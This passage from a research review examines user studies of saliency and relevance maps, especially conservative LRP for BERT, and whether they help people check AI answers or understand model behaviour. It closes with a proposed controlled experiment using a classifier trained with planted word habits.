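The evidence for over-reliance is better for other kinds of explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers decided which of the chatbot's responses included an explanation, so the result doesn't depend on who happened to trust the AI. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot both when it was right and when it was wrong.

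These explanations were written arguments for the answer. A map may well be less persuasive, because it contains no argument and readers have to work out why a highlighted word might matter. It is reasonable to worry that conservative LRP maps cause over-reliance, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla and colleagues also propose that people judge a map by comparing it with the words they would have highlighted themselves, which they call explanation confirmation bias. A reader who expects "posthumously" to matter and sees it highlighted would conclude that the map is good, whether or not BERT used that word.

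Confirmation bias here describes how people rate a map, not whether the map leads them to accept a wrong answer. An earlier seminar announcement from the University of Waterloo mixes the two. It attributes the negative correlation to a confirmation bias and says that helpful explanations "lead to" lower performance when the AI is wrong. The abstract of the published paper refers instead to the dilemma of AI errors and says that helpful explanations "can lead to" lower performance.

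The evidence for the bias comes mainly from quality ratings. Participants rated human highlights above those from Integrated Gradients when the answer was right (t = 4.33), but the difference was not significant when the answer was wrong. Pafla and colleagues reason that people agree on which words support a right answer, and that human highlights match those expectations better.

The pattern is compatible with such a bias, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Participants were supposed to use the map to check an answer, and the words that a person chose as evidence are likely to be useful for this, so preferring them would be sensible. The preference would be a mistake if participants took it as a sign that the map accurately described BERT, but nobody asked them whether they did.

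The result also concerns Integrated Gradients. Pafla and colleagues report no significant difference in quality between conservative LRP and any other condition, so we don't know whether the bias affects how people judge conservative LRP maps.

In a direct test, people would highlight the words they expect to matter before they see a map. Researchers could then check whether people give higher ratings to maps that match their own highlights, including maps known to be unfaithful. Pafla and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they collected highlights from one group and ratings from another.

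### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the conservative LRP condition, either with more people or with a newer model. In what is probably the closest experiment, *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues asked 40 people to compare LRP maps from fair and biased face-recognition models. But those models didn't use attention, so the study used ordinary LRP and didn't test the rules that make conservative LRP different.

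Recruiting enough people for a replication would be feasible. Under the assumptions above, about 274 people would be enough to compare conservative LRP with no map, and *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) describes testing seven saliency methods for text with 800 crowdworkers.

A larger replication might still find no benefit, because participants may not need the map. They could see the complete passage and read it in about a minute. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), almost everyone without an explanation mentioned using the evidence documents, and the researchers suspect that access to these documents made up for differences between explanations. Pafla and colleagues similarly suggest that maps may be more useful for texts longer than 175 words.

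Participants may also barely look at a map. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many people in an online study spent surprisingly little time on the explanations. Pafla and colleagues measured the total time per question, which doesn't separate reading the passage from studying the map.

Pooling existing studies doesn't settle the matter either. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 4,589 participants, but it compared people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no AI, so any improvement could have come from the AI's answers. The no-map condition of Pafla and colleagues avoids this problem because everyone in the study saw an answer and only the highlighting differed. That makes it the right comparison to repeat with a larger sample.

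## Choosing a task that shows whether people understand the model

People can judge an answer correctly without knowing anything about the model that gave it, as careful readers could in the study by Pafla and colleagues. Repeating that study with more people would show whether maps help people check answers, but not whether maps help them understand how the model works.

A relevance map might help someone predict what the model will do with a new input, make a better estimate of their own, judge whether the model is right, or discover a pattern in the model's behavior, such as relying on names. Predicting the model's behavior and discovering patterns in it require some knowledge of the model. People can do well at the other two tasks without understanding the model, because those tasks mainly require knowledge of the subject.

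### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues gave this task to 64 people with a technical background. The model was VGG16, a network that labels the objects in a photograph. Participants saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven.

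Participants received 12 similar photographs to help them with each new one, along with the network's output for each of the 12. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so participants had to work out from the examples what the network responds to.

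Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). That is 8.5 photographs out of 14 instead of 7.7. The maps did not change how confident people felt. Half of each group also saw the network's numerical scores for the examples, but the scores had no significant effect.

Both results are worse than they look, because someone who always predicted a detection would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 new photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. It had also done so in 9 of every 12 examples, so people could have learned from them to always predict a detection.

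Participants correctly predicted the network's output 79.4% of the time when it was right, but only 46.9% of the time when it detected a nonexistent animal and 36.7% when it missed a real one. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for these two errors, 49.2% and 43.8%. All the published numbers are consistent if the second pair covers only the participants who saw maps. In that case, maps would have raised accuracy from about 45% to 49% on false detections and from about 30% to 44% on missed animals, and hardly changed it on correct outputs.

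If this reading is right, the maps helped most with the network's mistakes, which is where people most need help. But the study used only four photographs of each kind of mistake, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate kinds of output. The result would also be surprising, because they found the maps of missed animals, which highlight very little, nearly useless.

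Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was using. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can point to, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colours.

This doesn't show that people learned something true from the maps, because nobody checked whether the network relied on legs. A map can only mark places in an image, so if poor lighting caused the network's mistakes, the maps may have drawn people's attention away from the cause.

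We can learn little about conservative LRP from the percentages, because the study used ordinary LRP. The two conservative rules apply to attention and LayerNorm, which VGG16 doesn't have. The task might be easier with text, since a word looks the same in every review while a leg looks different in every photograph. It might also be harder, because a word's effect on a transformer depends on the words around it. The study's design, in which people study examples with maps and then predict new outputs without them, is well suited to testing conservative LRP too.

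### Making a better estimate

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 participants guessed the ages of people in photographs. Some guessed alone, and others saw a model's estimate, with or without a map.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 |
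| Estimate and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and a faulty model's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

The model's own maps came from Integrated Gradients and mostly marked the face. The faulty maps came from another model, which Chu and colleagues trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age, so these maps often marked the background too. The random maps marked areas near the edge of the picture. Every estimate came from the same good model, so the trial varied the quality of the maps but not the quality of the estimates.

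The estimates helped, but adding a map, good or bad, made no significant difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing its real map.

Each condition had about 83 people, who each made about ten guesses. Chu and colleagues calculated that they had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. The true chance was probably lower, because they based the calculation on the number of guesses rather than the number of people. The trial is still good evidence against a large benefit, but a benefit of a few months remains possible.

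More worryingly, participants rated maps that missed the face almost as highly as maps that marked it. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed, they gave the real maps 5.37, the faulty ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71.

Faulty maps also didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's estimate. But the result is uncertain enough that random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's estimate, a sizeable change compared with the usual gap between the two.

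The trial can't show that people trust models too readily. The faulty maps described a different model from the one that produced the estimates, so they contained no information about whether those estimates were any good. One participant noticed that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed it because the ages sounded right. That was sensible, since the model was more accurate on average than people guessing alone. A study of whether people notice a bad model has to show them estimates from that model.

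A result in the appendix is more encouraging. Chu and colleagues went through 200 maps by hand, counted which regions were important and gave one group a written summary. It named the area around the eyes and lines on the face as the most important. This group didn't see the model's estimates, but its guesses were 1.2 years more accurate than those of people without help. Seeing the model's estimates improved guesses by 1.8 years. Maps of individual photographs, shown without estimates, had small, non-significant effects.

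The summary may have taught people where age shows in a face rather than how the model works, so advice from a portrait painter might have helped them just as much. Still, the trial suggests that people find a pattern across many maps more useful than one map at a time. Conservative LRP is well suited to such summaries because one can add up or average a word's relevance over many reviews. We can learn little else about conservative LRP from the trial, because the maps showed images and left out the signs of the relevance scores.

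### Judging whether a text classifier is right

*Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) is closer to conservative LRP because it used text and a transformer. The researchers showed 56 people ten online reviews that RoBERTa had classified as positive or negative, with five words highlighted in each review. In half of the reviews these were the words with the largest gradients, and in the other half they were random words from outside the top five.

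Participants said whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification. On average, they accepted 4.02 of the five real maps (about 80%) and 2.59 of the five random ones (about 52%). Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some highlighted words find a way to connect them.

The participants could tell real maps from random ones to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show whether maps help people notice wrong classifications. Rahimi and Jain assumed that all ten classifications were right, because the model had scored 95% on its test data. A participant who rejected a correct classification because of random highlights therefore got a point. The experiment also had no group without highlights.

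The question measures plausibility, so a participant who rejected a faithful map because it marked a name such as "barry" would have lost a point.

Two other text experiments did include people who saw no explanations, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed both in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but random highlights raised it by 7 (3 to 10). In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people classified the sentiment of product reviews, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

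Random highlights probably made people follow the model more, since they can't have taught anyone how it detects fake reviews. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that in Lai and Tan's experiment even random highlights increased trust in the model's predictions. According to Chu and colleagues, people spot fake reviews only 51% of the time on their own, while the model was right 87% of the time. People can therefore score higher by trusting the model, even if they don't understand it.

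Guo and colleagues also prove that a map adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who sees the text and the model's prediction and knows how both relate to the right answer. This is because the program computes the map from the text and the prediction, which this person already has. A map can therefore help real people only by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise miss or misuse. Most people can already tell whether a product review is positive, so the explanations could add little.

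It helps to try the task on a few people without maps first. If they already do nearly as well as anyone could, maps can't improve their results much.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker already knows how the model behaves, which isn't true of someone still learning about it. If a review contains both "dull" and "sequel" and the model classifies it as negative, that person can't tell from the text and the output which word was responsible, but a faithful map might show them. This is a good reason to test understanding with tasks about the model itself.

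### Finding a model's habits

Ali and colleagues used conservative LRP to look for gender bias in DistilBERT. The usual approach is to insert different names into a template such as "[name] is a successful [job title]" and compare the outputs. They worried that the model might behave unpredictably on such artificial sentences, so they instead calculated the relevance of names that already appeared in film reviews and ranked the names.

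They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "coen" ranked highest, and "chan" and male political figures ranked lowest. The highest-ranked woman was the talk-show host Sally Jesse Raphael, which they attribute to "raphael" being a typically male name.

The ranking is a good source of hypotheses, but Ali and colleagues don't report testing them by changing the names. Replacing "coen" with "chan" in the same review would show whether the output depends on the name. In a film review, "coen" probably refers to the Coen brothers, so the model may instead have learned that critics like their films. The explanation for "raphael" depends on a single person.

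Unlike the experiments on the other three tasks, this analysis used conservative LRP itself, on a language model. But only the method's inventors did the task. We don't know whether anyone else would find the same patterns, how many false leads they would follow, or whether they would do just as well by counting how often each name appears in positive reviews.

Researchers have tested this task with users for other methods. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the classifier less after they saw explanations of its mistakes. Their trust should have fallen, but the classifier's reliance on snow was unusually obvious.

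Guo and colleagues built a better-controlled version for text. They trained one transformer on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then had to decide whether a model had seen toxic comments in training, based on a list of that model's most important internal features. A list of five features improved accuracy by 4 points, but a single feature didn't improve it. The judge was another language model standing in for people, so these results are weak evidence about human readers. The design is still valuable because the researchers know the right answer, which nobody knows for the names in DistilBERT.

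### Results from many studies

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so their results don't depend on one set of questions. Haag's meta-analysis compared AI support with no support, and also compared people who saw an AI's predictions and explanations with people who saw only the predictions. The second comparison, which covers 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of the explanations.

Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The size of the improvement depended on the quality of the studies:

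| Risk of bias in the study | Improvement from explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The most reliable studies therefore found the smallest benefit. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored parts of the input, as LRP does, showed similar examples, or showed small changes to the input that would alter the output.

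These figures apply to people making decisions with the help of an AI. Haag excluded experiments in which participants predicted the model's output, so we can't infer from the small average benefit whether explanations help people understand a model.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes helped, but they often made no difference or made performance worse. The journal version (2025) adds that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect. If the same is true of text, replacing conservative LRP with AttnLRP is unlikely to change much for users.

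Heatmaps can help a lot on some tasks even when their average benefit across tasks is small. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which domain experts did real work with an AI, with or without heatmaps. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. One plausible reason is that an expert can inspect a marked spot and see whether something is wrong with it, whereas inspecting a highlighted word seldom settles a question.

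### A test for conservative LRP

A test of understanding should have a known right answer that people can't reach just by reading the text well. One way to do this is to build a specific tendency into a model and test whether relevance maps help people discover it.

Suppose researchers train BERT to classify film reviews, after changing some labels so that the word "sequel" makes the model predict "negative" and "festival" makes it predict "positive". Before involving participants, they check that adding or removing these words changes the output. They also check that the relevances add up to the score, apart from biases, and that the maps give both words large relevances with the right signs. If the maps don't show the effects of these words, the experiment can't test whether people can learn from maps.

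Each participant then studies 12 short reviews with the model's outputs, some of which are wrong. The participants belong to five groups:

| What the group sees in the 12 reviews | What a comparison with conservative LRP shows |
|---|---|
| No highlights | Whether the maps help at all |
| Emotional words from a dictionary, highlighted | Whether the maps do more than point to emotional words |
| The conservative LRP colours, shuffled among the words | Whether it matters which words have which colours |
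| Gradient × Input maps | Whether the two conservative rules matter to people |
| Conservative LRP maps | |

The shuffled colours are necessary because random highlights produced most of the benefit in the fake-review experiment. The dictionary highlights correspond to Pafla and colleagues' answer-only condition. Only the Gradient × Input group tests the "conservative" part of the method.

Next, everyone predicts the model's output for 16 new reviews without highlights. Eight of these contain neither word, and the model classifies them correctly, four as positive and four as negative. Four positive reviews contain "sequel", so the model classifies them as negative, and four negative reviews contain "festival", so it classifies them as positive.

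With this mixture, someone who always predicts "positive" gets 8 out of 16, and so does someone who judges each review for themselves and assumes the model agrees. Someone who has learned both of the model's habits gets 16. This avoids the problem in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, where always giving the same answer would have beaten the average participant.

A small pilot without maps would show whether people can work out the habits from the 12 examples. If they score 14, the examples are too easy. A second pilot, in which people know the habits from the start, would show whether a score of 16 is realistic. The researchers should also prepare several models with different pairs of words and assign them to participants at random, so that the result doesn't depend on how noticeable "sequel" is.

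#### Training and measurements

Chu and colleagues gave their participants only a short guide and acknowledge that thorough training might have changed the results. In an earlier experiment, though, training didn't help people who could also see the model's predictions. In this study, everyone would practise on a simple classifier, and the researchers would then reveal its rule. The lesson should explain what the colours mean and warn that long words tend to look more important than they are.

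Researchers can then use a short quiz to exclude people who haven't understood. They should give the quiz before assigning people to groups, because excluding participants afterwards can make the groups differ. Haag counts such exclusions as a source of bias.

The main result is the number of correct predictions, and the researchers should commit to this measure in advance. Participants then list the words they think influence the model, and the researchers can compare these lists with the habits they planted. Finally, participants rate how helpful the maps were. If people rate the maps highly but don't predict better, the maps have persuaded them without helping them understand the model.

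The groups need to be fairly large. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an increase from 50% to 60% correct requires about 384 independent predictions per group. But one person's answers will be strongly correlated, because someone who notices how the model responds to a particular word will get most of the reviews containing it right. If that correlation is 0.3, the test needs about 132 people per group, or 660 in total. Comparing only conservative LRP with no highlights would need 264.

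#### Interpreting the result

If the conservative LRP group clearly beats all the others, the maps convey something about the model that the other displays don't. If the LRP group does no better than the group with shuffled colours, any advantage over the group without highlights probably comes from people reading more carefully. If the LRP group matches the Gradient × Input group, conservation may still matter to engineers, but the test would give no evidence that conservation matters to these readers.

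Success would show only that people can learn about the model's simple habits from the maps. A habit that involves several words, such as misreading "not bad", would be harder to learn about from a map. Failure would be more informative than in earlier studies, because the researchers would have checked that the maps show the habits and that participants can read the maps.

The test also doesn't replace a study of whether maps help people catch wrong answers. A company that wants maps for that purpose should test them on its own task, with a realistic share of wrong answers and the same kinds of control groups.

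Studies of newer tools may need one more group of participants. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that shows a heatmap of a language model's output alongside an explanation of the heatmap written by another model. If people learn more from such a tool, comparing them with a group that reads only the text would show whether the heatmap helped.
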